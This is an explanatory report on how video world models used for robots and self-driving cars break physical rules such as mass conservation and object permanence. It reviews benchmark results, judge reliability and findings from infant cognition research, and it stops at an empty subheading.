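# Physics Errors in AI-Generated Video: Vanishing Objects, Changing Amounts of Matter, and the Risk for Robots and Self-Driving Cars

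## What are video world models, and what counts as a physics error in their output?

A video world model is an AI model that generates video of what happens next from a starting image and often an action, such as a set of robot arm commands or the path a car will take. Engineers use these models to simulate a robot's grasp or a car's turn and see how it ends without trying it in the real world. The models are closely related to systems that generate video from text, and their output can look just as convincing. It can still show impossible events, such as a cup that slides behind a box and is gone when the box moves away, or a gripper that sinks into the table.

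The term "world model" is older than generated video. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to theories that people carry a simplified picture of their surroundings in their heads, and to an early control system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict the next input from past inputs and actions. Some researchers reserve the term for a learned rule that gives the next state and reward, while others apply it to any general-purpose simulator. Some world models predict only abstract codes, not images, but this report covers those that output video.

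### How a model generates video

Raw video is bulky, so most current models compress it first. An encoder network turns the frames into a much smaller grid of numbers, called latent codes, and a decoder turns the codes back into frames. In NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), a family of models for robots and vehicles, each code covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels over four frames, about a sixth of a second at 24 frames per second.

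The model then generates new codes by a process called denoising. In the version that *OnlineWM* (2026) describes, training starts from the codes $z$ of a real clip and mixes in random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,z + \sigma\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma$ runs from 0 (clean video) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture and learns to predict $\varepsilon - z$, the direction from the clean video to the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction until it reaches clean codes. Different starting noise gives a different clip, so the same scene and action can lead to several futures.

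A model can denoise a whole clip at once or go piece by piece. According to *Causal Forcing* (2026), the first method currently gives better overall quality, but no frame appears until the model has finished them all, which rules out reacting to events along the way. Interactive models therefore work in chunks. The base model in *OnlineWM* produces 16 frames at a time, and the probability of a whole clip is a product over its chunks:

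$$p(z_{1:N}) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(z_t \mid z_{<t},\, a_t,\, c)$$

Each chunk $z_t$ depends on all earlier chunks, the current action $a_t$, and shared context $c$, such as a text prompt. A video of the future made chunk by chunk in this way is called a rollout. A mistake in one chunk becomes part of the input to the next.

The inputs that steer a clip are called its conditioning. Text describes the event, an image sets the opening frame, and an action specifies what a car or robot does. A model is action-conditioned if its video should depend on the action it receives. NVIDIA calls this mode of Cosmos 3 "forward dynamics". Action codes sit between consecutive video codes, each describing the transition from one to the next. For a car, the action includes only the change in the vehicle's own position and orientation, while for a robot arm it also includes the motion of the hand and the opening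 of the gripper.

Unlike a classical simulation, the usual design keeps no list of objects and no figure for how much water is in the glass. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. In control theory, an engineer picks physical variables $x$ to describe a system. One equation updates $x$ over time, and a second, $y = g(x)$, calculates what a sensor would register. A cup behind a box stays in $x$ even when it doesn't appear in $y$. Most large video models are "stateless" because the history of frames serves as the state. Once the cup is out of view, the network can only infer from earlier frames that it should still be there.

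Training can still leave the network with internal patterns that track objects, and Wang and colleagues credit leading models with learning a fair amount about gravity, collisions and hidden objects without explicit instruction. But nothing in the design requires the amount of matter to stay the same, so a model can generate a clip where it changes. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Princeton and Temple universities, describes some models that do have an explicit store, tying their predictions to a 3D representation such as a point cloud. This helps to fix where surfaces are, but a set of surface points does not by itself give the volume of liquid in a jug.

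### Three rules that generated video can break

A physics violation is an event in a video that could not happen in the scene shown, regardless of image quality. A video can break many physical laws, including gravity, but three rules are especially important for machines that handle or avoid objects.

**Mass conservation** means that matter neither appears nor disappears. *T2VPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark covering 12 physical laws, tests this rule with scenes where matter changes form but not quantity, such as ice melting in a sealed container. In a clip from *VideoPhy-2* (2025), a person tears a playing card in half, and human raters objected that paper had appeared out of nowhere. In another clip, liquid pours into a beaker and the level does not rise.

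Video doesn't show mass directly, so people judge whether it is conserved from the visible volume, size and number of objects. These can be misleading, since popcorn swells in the pan without gaining mass. Benchmarks also define mass conservation differently. *WorldModelBench* (2025) combines it with solid mechanics in a single test, which requires that objects do not deform or distort irregularly. A brick that bends like rubber fails that test even if no matter appears or disappears. Scores for "mass conservation" from two benchmarks may therefore measure different things.

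**Object permanence** is the principle that an object continues to exist, with the same identity and properties, while it is hidden or out of frame. A video breaks this principle if a mug slides behind a cereal box, nobody touches it, and it is gone when someone lifts the box away. The idea comes from research on infants. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) credits it to a 1991 study by Renée Baillargeon and Julie DeVos.

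**Solidity.** Two solid objects cannot occupy the same place or pass through each other. A hand that reaches through a closed refrigerator door breaks this rule. Some benchmarks use the term "impenetrability" instead.

The rules overlap in some cases. IntPhys is a set of computer-rendered scenes in matched possible and impossible versions. According to *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), an object that passes through a screen in IntPhys counts as a failure of continuity, the rule that things move along connected paths, while two objects that pass through each other count as a failure of solidity. Most people would see much the same event in both, so how an error is labeled is often a matter of convention.

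### Faults that are not physics violations

Suppose the instruction is to pour water from a jug into an empty glass. The video can go wrong in several ways, and only the first is a physics violation.

| What the video shows | Kind of fault |
|---|---|
| The jug empties into the glass, nothing spills, and the glass stays empty | Physics violation (mass conservation) |
| Glass and water smear into a grey patch | Poor image quality |
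| The arm wipes the table instead | Failure to follow the prompt |
| The picture jumps to a full glass seen from the other side | Camera cut |
| The water runs down the outside of the glass | Possible, if unlikely |

Real clips don't sort as neatly as the table suggests. In *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, Chen and Zhu (2026) separate "perceptual" errors, such as blurred textures, from "dynamical" ones, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it, and they regard the first kind as merely aesthetic. That seems right for film, but in a robot rollout, a smudge over the fingertips can hide whether the grasp held, which may be the only thing the engineer wanted to know.

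*CoVEBench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, also separates physics errors from generation artifacts. It counts intersecting objects, broken inertia and wrong shadows as physics errors, and flicker, ghosting, warping and "sudden mutations" as artifacts. But a mutation such as a spoon turning into a fork also violates object permanence as defined above, because the object loses its identity.

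Video models often fail to follow instructions. Mei and colleagues report that models usually show the right actor but often carry out only part of the requested action, and that the camera may drift even when the prompt calls for a fixed one. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) first check that the requested action and the requested interruption of the view both took place, and they drop the clip from further scoring if either is missing. If nobody tips the first domino, for example, the clip is no evidence of how well the model simulates falling dominoes. In an action-conditioned model, failing to follow instructions can do as much harm as an impossible event. If the command was to move a robot arm right and the video shows it moving left, the motion may obey physics in every frame, but the video predicts the result of a different action.

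Cuts are harder to distinguish from physics errors. Mei and colleagues note that many training sets contain rapid shot changes, which developers try to remove by splitting videos into continuous clips. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) likewise excludes multi-shot clips from one of the two collections of real videos behind its benchmark. Automatic scores can still fail to distinguish a cut from a vanishing object. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) computes a "visual integrity" score from image features, but a low value can mean a cut, a disappearance or an object whose identity has drifted, so someone has to look at the clip to find out which. The distinction matters less for a camera bolted to a car, because it cannot cut to another angle and any jump in the picture is an error of some kind.

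An unlikely future is an error only if the model generates it too often. Ma and colleagues limit their physics check to active violations, such as smoke that sinks, and separately score whether a process progressed at all.

The reverse case matters more for safety, because a rollout can obey every rule and still be wrong. For example, the first version of *Cosmos Policy* (2026), a robot control system from NVIDIA and Stanford University, had learned only from demonstrations and could fail to predict that the gripper would lose hold of the slider on a ziploc bag. Since a gripper can physically keep its hold, no test for impossible events would have caught the error.

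### What robotics and driving use the videos for

Mei and colleagues reviewed papers made public up to December 2025 and sorted the robotics work into four uses. All four involve a policy, the program that chooses a robot's or vehicle's actions based on its sensor data.

One use is making training data. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers generate videos of a robot doing the task and train on those. The survey's example is DreamGen, which uses a video model to produce the clips and a second network, an inverse dynamics model, to estimate which actions would have caused the motion. The added data can improve a robot's success rate. In results that *Cosmos Policy* compiles for 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the robot policy GR00T-N1 succeeded 49.6% of the time when trained on 300 demonstrations per task, and 57.6% after DreamGen added 10,000 synthetic ones.

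Developers can also train a policy by trial and error inside the model. In World-Env, the survey's example, an action-conditioned video model replaces the real environment. A vision-language judge, an AI model that answers questions about video, supplies the reward based on the frames. Errors can come from both the video and the judge, and Mei and colleagues warn that such judges hallucinate too.

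Policy evaluation means estimating how well or how safely a finished policy performs. Veo-Robotics, for example, adapts Google's Veo 2 model to evaluate policies for a two-armed robot. In this closed-loop simulation, the policy chooses an action, the model generates what the cameras would then show, and the policy responds to the new images. Evaluators score these simulated runs, or rollouts, and combine the scores into a success rate. They can also edit the starting image to add an unfamiliar object or a hazard they wouldn't want to stage with real hardware.

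These three uses are offline, meaning that no machine acts on the video while it plays. They reduce the need for trials on hardware, which *PlayWorld* (2026) describes as much of their appeal. An error reaches a machine later, through the policy that engineers install or through a decision to approve it. People have time to inspect the clips before then, though they may not do so.

The fourth use is choosing among actions while the system is running. The survey's example, FLIP, generates candidate actions, produces video of what would follow, and searches through the branches for the best plan. *Cosmos Policy* describes a similar loop on a real robot. The policy proposes several actions, and for each one the model makes three predictions of what the cameras will show at the end of the movement. It then makes five estimates of how promising each predicted outcome is, and the robot executes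 the action with the highest combined estimate. This raised the average score on two difficult tasks by 12.5 points, but choosing two seconds of movement took about five seconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels roughly 70 metres in that time, so such a search would be too slow for traffic.

The distinction between offline and live use is not always clear. NovaFlow, another system in the survey, generates a video of the task, extracts the object's path from it, and has the robot reproduce that path, so a physically impossible video feeds almost directly into the robot's movement.

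Mei and colleagues concentrate on robot arms and leave driving largely to other surveys, but the uses they describe also apply to driving. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) lists policy learning, planning, simulation, evaluation and data generation, and connects them to navigation and autonomous driving. The technology for robots and vehicles is also converging. NVIDIA trains a single network, Cosmos 3, on the motions of both vehicles and robot arms.

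## Do generated videos keep the amount of matter constant?

Not reliably. How often the amount changes is hard to establish, because most scores labelled "mass conservation" measure something broader or something else.

### How the amount goes wrong

The clearest examples involve liquids, such as the beaker whose level does not rise as liquid pours in. *Physics-Grounded Fluid Video Generation with a Simulation Dataset and Dual-Stream Optical-Flow Supervision* (Su, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same fault in Wan 2.1, an open video model from Alibaba, along with streams that break apart in mid-air and sudden changes in volume. The level can also rise too far, or fail to rise when a solid object is submerged. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) scores that last case under its own law, "displacement", rather than under "continuity", which a liquid breaks by disappearing or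 coming from nowhere. Separate scores are useful because a video can show a stream arcing and splashing convincingly even though the glass never fills.

Solid objects in generated videos can swell and shrink. In a clip from *RISE-Video* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether video generators follow unstated rules, a green toy cube stretches into a longer brick while it moves and then turns back into a cube. Anyone who compared only the first and last frames would miss the change. One of the three AI judges that rated the clip gave it full marks.

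Objects also change in number. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) checks generated robot videos for three such events. In a duplication, two copies of the object the robot is handling appear in one frame, similar in size and not overlapping. In a pop-in, a new copy appears elsewhere while the original is still in view. An object counts as vanished if the tracking software loses it inside the picture before the video ends and never finds it again.

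Pieces can also merge on contact, as when a gripper pushes one grape against another and only one grape remains. RoboProbe could miss this error if the grape that disappears is the one the gripper isn't handling. Its tracking software follows only the handled object, and the AI model that checks everything else, using 16 frames, looks for things that appear or double, not things that disappear. The benchmark includes pouring tasks, but none of its five measures covers the amount of liquid.

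Even software that measures size can miss large changes in volume. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) uses object outlines to check AI judges, which can report duplications and disappearances that never happened. One of its tests detects a change of shape only if the outline's area is less than 0.42 times or more than 2.4 times the original in at least two samples. An object that grew evenly to 2.4 times its area would have $2.4^{1.5} \approx 3.7$ times its volume, so an object could double in volume without being flagged by this test. Some margin is hard to avoid, because a ball that rolls toward the camera also covers more of the picture.

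### Checking a pour

Suppose water stands 8 cm deep in a straight-sided glass with an inner radius of 3 cm. Its volume is

$$V = \pi r^2 h = \pi \times 3^2 \times 8 \approx 226 \text{ cm}^3$$

Someone pours all of it into an empty glass with a radius of 4 cm. The level there should reach

$$h = \frac{226}{\pi \times 4^2} \approx 4.5 \text{ cm}$$

If the video shows 6 cm, the second glass holds about 302 cm³ of water. That is roughly 75 cm³, or a third, more than the original amount.

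Few viewers would spot this by eye. The correct result, a drop from 8 cm to 4.5 cm, may look more like an error than the wrong one. AI models can also miss the error. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) describes a test in which the volume of liquid was not conserved, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the levels from frame to frame and concluded that the amounts were equal.

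The calculation also assumes measurements that a single camera doesn't provide, such as the thickness of the glass and its distance from the camera. If 4 cm is the outer radius and the wall is 5 mm thick, the water has a radius of only 3.5 cm and should reach 5.9 cm, so the 6 cm in the video is almost exactly right. If the second glass stands a little nearer to the camera and looks 10% larger, every measured length is 10% too long and the calculated volume is $1.1^3 \approx 1.33$ times too large. Either mistake is enough to create or hide the missing third.

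Some of the liquid may also be out of sight, left behind in the first glass or running down the far side of the second, so a slightly low level is weak evidence that the video lost water. If the water comes from an opaque jug, viewers can't tell how much there was to begin with, so a high level doesn't show that the video added water. Froth can raise the level without adding mass.

A viewer can therefore be fairly sure whether the amount of matter stayed constant in only two kinds of case. One is a gross error, such as a steady stream into a glass that stays empty. The other is a scene that allows a direct comparison. If someone pours liquid from one clear glass into an identical one beside it, at the same distance from a fixed camera, the level must fall in the first by as much as it rises in the second, whatever their radius. Most test prompts don't set up such a comparison.

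### Human ratings and a trained judge in 2025

The figures from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones tested. For *T2VPhysBench*, published in May 2025, three students rated videos from ten models, with seven prompts for each law. A video scored 0 if it did not show the intended behavior at all, 0.25 if it clearly violated the law, 0.5 if it was largely right and 1 if it was fully right. On conservation laws, the models averaged between 0.13 (Dreamina and LTX Video) and 0.29 (Wan 2.1). All ten did worse on these laws than on Newton's laws.

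That category pools four laws, covering energy, mass, linear momentum and angular momentum, so a figure skater who fails to spin faster when she pulls in her arms lowers the score as much as a glass that fails to fill. T2VPhysBench shows a separate score for mass only in a chart. If the four laws count equally, a model that averages 0.13 across them can have scored at most 0.52 on mass, and only if it scored zero on the other three. Wan 2.1's average of 0.29 is compatible with any mass score.

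The researchers also tried adding hints to the prompts, first by naming the law and then by explaining it. Scores for Newton's third law rose from 0.25 to 0.88, but scores for most laws did not improve significantly, and the score for Hooke's law, which concerns springs, fell from 0.50 to 0.38. One of the mass prompts, for a video of water going from one cup into an empty one, already included the rule that the total amount remains the same, so omitting the rule can't explain any failures there.

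*WorldModelBench*, from February 2025, has an item called "mass", on which human raters gave 14 models between 0.25 and 0.88. That item is about deformation, so it covers the stretching cube but not the pour. On a separate item for whether liquids flow unnaturally, every model scored between 0.92 and 0.99. Those scores are probably high partly because many of the 350 scenes, which include driving and robotics, contain no liquid. A video of a glass that never fills could pass both items, since the glass keeps its shape and the water may fall naturally.

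WorldModelBench trained a vision-language judge on its human labels so that later models could be scored without new raters. The judge got between 24% and 30% of the physics labels wrong, depending on the prompting method, compared with 36% or more for GPT-4o. Its total score for each model was still within 7% of the human total, because many of the errors cancel out over hundreds of clips. That doesn't help an engineer who needs to assess a single clip. The judge also tends to overrate models, giving 13 of the 14 a higher total than the human raters did.

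### Near-perfect scores in 2026

Qwen, an AI team at Alibaba, published WorldModelBench results for eleven models in its *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (June 2026). The report mentions no human raters for this test, so the scores presumably come from the trained judge.

| Model | Mass (0–1) | Fluid (0–1) | Frame quality (0–1) | Following instructions (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.59 |
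| Qwen-RobotWorld | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 2.33 |
| LVP | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 2.01 |
| Cosmos | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.14 |
| Sora 2 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 2.21 |
| Veo 3 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.52 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.50 |
| WoW | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 2.05 |
| LTX-2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.97 |
| Vidar | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.62 |
| GigaWorld | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 2.13 |

General-purpose video generators score from 0.60 to 1.00 on mass. Two models built for robotics, Vidar and GigaWorld, score below 0.60, while Qwen's robotics model ranks at the top.

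A score of 1.00, rounded to two decimals over 350 clips, means that the judge failed at most one clip. Objects that visibly bend or melt must therefore be rare in the best models' output, at least in scenes like these, unless the judge overlooks them. The rise from 0.88 in 2025 to 1.00 in 2026 is not a reliable measure of progress, because people gave the first score and a judge that tends to be more generous probably gave the second.

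The mass item also seems to reflect general picture quality. The four models that score below 0.7 on mass are the four with the lowest frame quality. This pattern suggests that the item measures warping and smearing more than the amount of matter.

A high physics score is also easier to get when little happens in a video, since water cannot disappear during a pour if nobody pours. Kling 2.6 has perfect marks on all five physics items but the lowest score of the eleven models for following instructions. The benchmark gives zero for following instructions when the subject is missing or stays still, and one point when it moves but does the wrong thing. Qwen does not report whether stillness explains Kling's result.

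PhyGround, published in May 2026, has 250 prompts that state the expected outcome, to push models to show the event being tested. For example, a prompt about a ball rolling across a table also says that the ball reaches the edge and falls off. Lin and colleagues had 459 people rate about 13 videos each on a scale from 1 to 5, so that slight and serious faults could receive different scores. They argue that recent models get full marks too easily under WorldModelBench's 0-or-1 scoring for it to distinguish between them.

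In PhyGround, average fluid scores ranged from 2.71 out of 5 for a small version of Wan 2.2 to 3.65 for Google's Veo 3.1. LTX-2 received 3.04 from PhyGround's raters but has a perfect 1.00 for fluids in Qwen's table. The prompts differ, and PhyGround's fluid score averages several laws, including how a liquid flows and how it meets a boundary, so 3.04 is not a measure of lost water. Still, the contrast is a good reason to treat the 1.00 with caution.

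### Pouring, splashing and attempts to fix them

Su and colleagues attribute errors with liquids mainly to the training data. Ordinary clips come with almost no explicit information about motion, so a model learns what water looks like without learning how it moves. To supply that information, they simulated 1,458 pours, varying the container, the speed and angle of the tilt, the height of the drop and the amount of liquid. They added 180 simulations of sloshing and 2,320 real clips. They then gave Wan 2.1 a second, small decoder that outputs the movement of every pixel, and fed its features into the decoder that produces the picture. They left the main denoising network unchanged.

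This helped somewhat. In the larger of two versions, the share of clips that an automatic rater gave at least 4 out of 5 for physical plausibility rose from 70% to 78.75%. The rating covers gravity, collisions and the direction of splashes as well as whether the water level rises correctly, so it is unclear how much of the gain concerns the amount of water.

The rater, which comes from the VideoPhy-2 benchmark, can also give high scores to unrealistic motion. In *Fluid-Gen-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of score on scenes where an object moves through a liquid. An older system called PhysGen3D, which slides the object over a liquid that stays almost frozen, averaged 4.79 out of 5, higher than their own method and all three ordinary video generators they tested. They attribute this to the rater giving higher scores to smooth, cautious motion. Su and colleagues'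 result doesn't rest on the rater alone. Their clips were also rated more realistic than the original model's by 36 people, by 2.87 to 2.25 on a four-point scale, though that comparison covered only ten scenes.

Huang and colleagues add a physics simulator to an unmodified video model. Their system builds a 3D scene from the starting image, simulates the liquid as moving particles, and uses the result to steer the video during denoising. On 43 scenes, this cut the gap between the liquid's motion in the video and in the simulation by 68% to 84%, depending on the generator. A particle simulation keeps the amount of liquid constant as long as the program neither adds nor deletes particles. The amount can still change in the finished video, because the simulation's influence weakens during denoising so that the generator can fill in droplets and texture. The reported error measures only motion,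 so it doesn't show whether the liquid's volume stayed constant.

Smoke and fire are harder to judge, because smoke thins out as it spreads and the visible cloud is a poor guide to how much there is. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FluidGen*, trained a model on more than 35,000 clips of such scenes to predict a velocity for the fluid at every pixel alongside the picture. They then trained it further to prefer samples whose velocities looked realistic. In principle, velocities could expose a conservation error. Water barely changes in density, so as much must flow into any small region as flows out:

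$$\nabla \cdot \mathbf{v} = 0$$

Zheng and colleagues reward properties such as swirl, steadiness and variety of direction, but do not list this balance among them. It would not hold exactly for hot, expanding gas in any case. The balance would be most useful for liquids, which they leave to future work.

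## Do objects in generated video continue to exist when they are hidden?

A mug can't be seen while it is behind a cereal box, so researchers can only judge a video model by what it shows when the mug reappears or should have reappeared. They took this approach from experiments with infants, who can't say what they believe is behind the box. In these tests, current models often lose or alter hidden objects, and they rarely show the correct result when something should have changed out of sight.

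### From surprised infants to generated video

When the psychologist Jean Piaget covered a toy with a cloth, infants younger than about nine months did not try to lift the cloth, although they could lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that young infants do not understand that objects continue to exist when hidden. But the task requires an infant to combine two actions, lifting the cloth and grasping the toy. An infant who can't yet do that would fail even if she knew the toy was there.

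Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, used a test that required infants only to look. They showed 21 infants a wooden screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. Then they put a yellow box behind it. In one event, the rising screen hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the other, the screen kept going through the space where the box stood, and the box was intact when the screen returned. The experimenters used a one-way mirror to switch unnoticed to a second screen with no box behind it.

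Infants who think a hidden box no longer exists should look longer at the 120-degree movement, because it is new. Instead, the infants looked longer at the 180-degree movement. In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood to one side of the screen's path, and the infants showed no overall preference. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds expect a hidden box to stay where it was and to stop the screen, so the experiment tests object permanence and solidity together.

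In Baillargeon (1986), a toy car rolled down a ramp and behind a screen. Infants looked longer when the car came out the other side even though a hidden box should have blocked it. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) repeated the drawbridge test with younger infants and is the source of the often quoted age of three and a half months.

Psychologists still disagree about what the longer looks mean. In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) varied which screen event 36 infants got used to first and found that a preference for new or familiar sights could explain the looking times without any belief about the box. A test based on pupil size found signs of object permanence at 18 months but not at 10, according to *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously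 represent occluded objects*. The dispute matters little for tests of video models, which borrow the scenes but don't depend on what infants believe.

Infants watched a finished event and needed only to notice that something was wrong, while experimenters measured their surprise. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* that, in their own versions of the occlusion and barrier scenes, a video generator has to produce the event. It must show the right number of objects, with the right colors, in the right place and at the right time. Researchers can also look inside a network, as *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) does to find out what a video predictor retains of a hidden object.

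### What a correct continuation keeps

Most tests follow one of four designs.

| Design | Example | What should stay the same | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object passes behind a screen | Three balls roll into tunnels side by side | Number, color, size, lane and direction | The balls come out at the far end |
| A screen covers a group and then uncovers it | A panel slides in front of three objects and away again | Number, identity and arrangement | Nothing |
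| A container carries an object | A ball is under one of three cups on a turntable, which makes half a turn | The ball, and which cup covers it | The ball's place in the room |
| The camera looks away | A cat jumps onto a bed while the camera points elsewhere | The cat and the room | The cat is now on the bed |

Reproducing the last clear view is enough only in the second design, because in the others the model has to infer a position or condition that no frame has shown.

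### A ranking without an error rate

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, WROP (World Reasoning with Object Permanence), consists of 150 small programs, each of which generates variations on one scene in the 3D software Blender. Ninety programs test object permanence, in three families that match the first three rows of the table. The other sixty test solidity, in families where objects meet barriers, lose their support or collide. Each clip lasts five seconds. The model receives the first half and a text prompt and must generate the second half, which contains the crucial event.

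The exam has 300 questions, two from each program, and Zhang and colleagues ran 14 models on it. In the tunnel scene, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced a fourth ball. In the sliding-panel scene, Seedance 2.5 generated an oversized panel that slid across an empty area while the objects stayed partly visible beside it. All three objects then appeared out of the empty area. The same model's video showed the turntable rotating correctly, but when the cup now at the front was lifted, the ball was under it. The ball had stayed in its old place in the picture while the cup that covered it moved to the back.

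To rank the models, 20 people compared pairs of clips without knowing which models had made them. Zhang and colleagues turned 361 of these judgments into Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has rating $R_B$, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3 tied for first place with 1,724 points. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on WROP scenes came third with 1,680, and MAGI-1 came last with 1,248. Grok Imagine, the next best of the models that continue a video from its last frame, scored 1,457. The trained model's lead of about 220 points over Grok Imagine means that raters should prefer it in roughly 78% of comparisons between the two.

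These results do not show how often a model gets the event right. The average rating is set at 1,500 and would be the same if every model passed every question or failed every one. The two leading models won 77.9% of their comparisons, but a clip can win because the other one is worse. Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of the 300 questions any model answered correctly. Their automatic scores measure how closely a clip resembles the reference animation, so a clip that merely repeats the static scene can score well. The leading models do make errors. In one example, a ball meets a hole half its diameter, and both models show it rolling straight through.

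The ranking also mixes different skills, because raters considered the text prompt, natural motion and object permanence together. Seven of the 14 models are editing tools that repaint the frames they receive, and Zhang and colleagues write that these can't depict what happens after the input ends. Four of them still rank above Grok Imagine, so raters probably rewarded clean pictures as well as correct reappearances. The two top-ranked models use the input only as a visual reference and regenerate the whole event on their own timeline, whereas a rollout has to start from the robot's current camera view.

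Zhang and colleagues created their model, PWM-WROP, by training a 16-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 family on 1.5 million clips, 10,000 from each program. It ranked first for covered groups and third in the other two permanence families, although its video is only 320 by 192 pixels. It ranked eighth in collisions. These rankings are rough because each family had fewer than 100 comparisons across all 14 models.

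How much the training helped is unknown, because the raters never saw clips the same model made before the training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's lead over other continuation models can't be credited to training alone, because the models also differ in architecture. The exam questions also came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the model had already seen thousands of variations on every scene in the exam. Testing it on programs left out of the training would help show whether it has learned something more general.

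### Remembering a scene and following a process

Ma and colleagues report absolute rates. Their benchmark, STEVO-Bench, has 225 tasks in which the view is interrupted during a process such as a match burning down or water filling a glass. The prompt asks for a piece of cardboard or a curtain to block the view, or for a light to be switched off. Models with a steerable camera are instead told to turn the camera away and back.

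These tasks need more than a memory of the scene. Suppose a glass holds 60 ml of water and fills at 20 ml per second when the camera turns away for five seconds. A perfect memory of the scene gives

$$\hat{s}(t_1) = s(t_0) = 60 \text{ ml}$$

where $s$ is the amount of water, $t_0$ the moment the glass leaves the view and $t_1$ the moment it returns. The correct amount also includes what flowed in between:

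$$s(t_1) = s(t_0) + \int_{t_0}^{t_1} r(t)\,dt = 60 + 20 \times 5 = 160 \text{ ml}$$

To get this right, a model has to track the rate $r$ and the elapsed time, and stop the rise if the glass overflows. A benchmark that hides only static scenes can't detect the difference, because both formulas give the same answer when $r$ is zero.

STEVO-Bench scores coherence and progress separately. A clip is coherent if nothing vanishes, jumps or appears without cause and the scene does not reset. It shows progress if the process continued while it was out of view. A clip fully succeeds only if it meets both criteria and its physics is plausible.

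| Model | Coherent | Progress | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 66.5% | 17.4% | 8.7% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 69.7% | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Wan 2.2 | 58.4% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| Genie 3 | 27.3% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-World | 76.3% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| GEN3C | 82.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HunyuanWorld-Play | 88.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The coherence column is the closest of these figures to an error rate for object permanence. About a third of the clips from Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro failed this check, though it also counts cuts as failures. The models in the last two rows brought back much the same scene, but the process did not advance in any of their clips. VMem, which has a dedicated memory module, similarly recalled the opening frame quite accurately but did not advance the process. Ma and colleagues conclude that such modules strengthen the bias toward static scenes.

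The models can often generate the same processes in full view. Averaged over Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process progressed in 84.6% of clips without an interruption and 17.4% with one. Full success fell from 46.2% to 12.4%. The 12.4% figure is higher than either model's rate in the table, so the comparison probably used a different selection of clips. Ma and colleagues also found the reverse problem in steerable models, where the process continues but the camera does not move as instructed. In one clip, a rocket launched as requested, but the camera tilted up to follow it instead of turning right.

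An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the clips. It agreed with human raters on progress 79.5% of the time, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other. The benchmark dates from March 2026, and most of the models it tested date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

### Cameras that never look away

*Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models against 360 reference clips. Of these, 196 were rendered in a game engine and 164 were filmed. The filmed clips show processes such as pouring powder. In every clip, the object is visible, disappears as the camera turns away, and reappears. The model receives the first frame, a prompt and, if it accepts one, the camera path. The results are harder to interpret because a model can do well on some memory scores by keeping the object in view.

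The main memory score depends on whether software can find the object in the frames where it should be back. If there are $n_R$ such frames, and the software finds the object in $n_d$ of them with confidence $p_i$, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d} p_i$$

HunyuanWorld-Play scored highest at 0.58, followed by LingBot-World at 0.38. A score of 0.58 could mean a confident detection in 58% of the frames or a doubtful one in all of them, so the scores are not success rates. They are also lenient, because the software looks for any object that matches a text description and does not check whether it is the same object or in the right condition. If a half-melted candle left the view and a new one came back, the clip could still score well.

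LTX-Video came third with 0.33, but it barely moves the camera, so the object never leaves the frame. It also scored highest, with 57 out of 100, when an AI judge answered questions about memory from the video. HunyuanWorld-Play scored 55.6 but followed the camera path much more closely, with 70 out of 100 for camera control compared with LTX-Video's 17. Chen and colleagues therefore advise reading the memory and camera-control scores together.

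Lu and colleagues avoid this problem in WRBench by scoring memory only if the object left the view and came back clearly enough to judge. Of the 9,600 videos they generated with 23 models, only 2,073 (about 22%) met that condition. The share was 3.3% for Kling 2.6, which receives only a text request to move the camera, and 73% for GEN3C, which builds a 3D record of the scene from an existing video. The memory scores of models like Kling therefore rest on very few videos, which may not be typical.

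### Changes of place and changes of state

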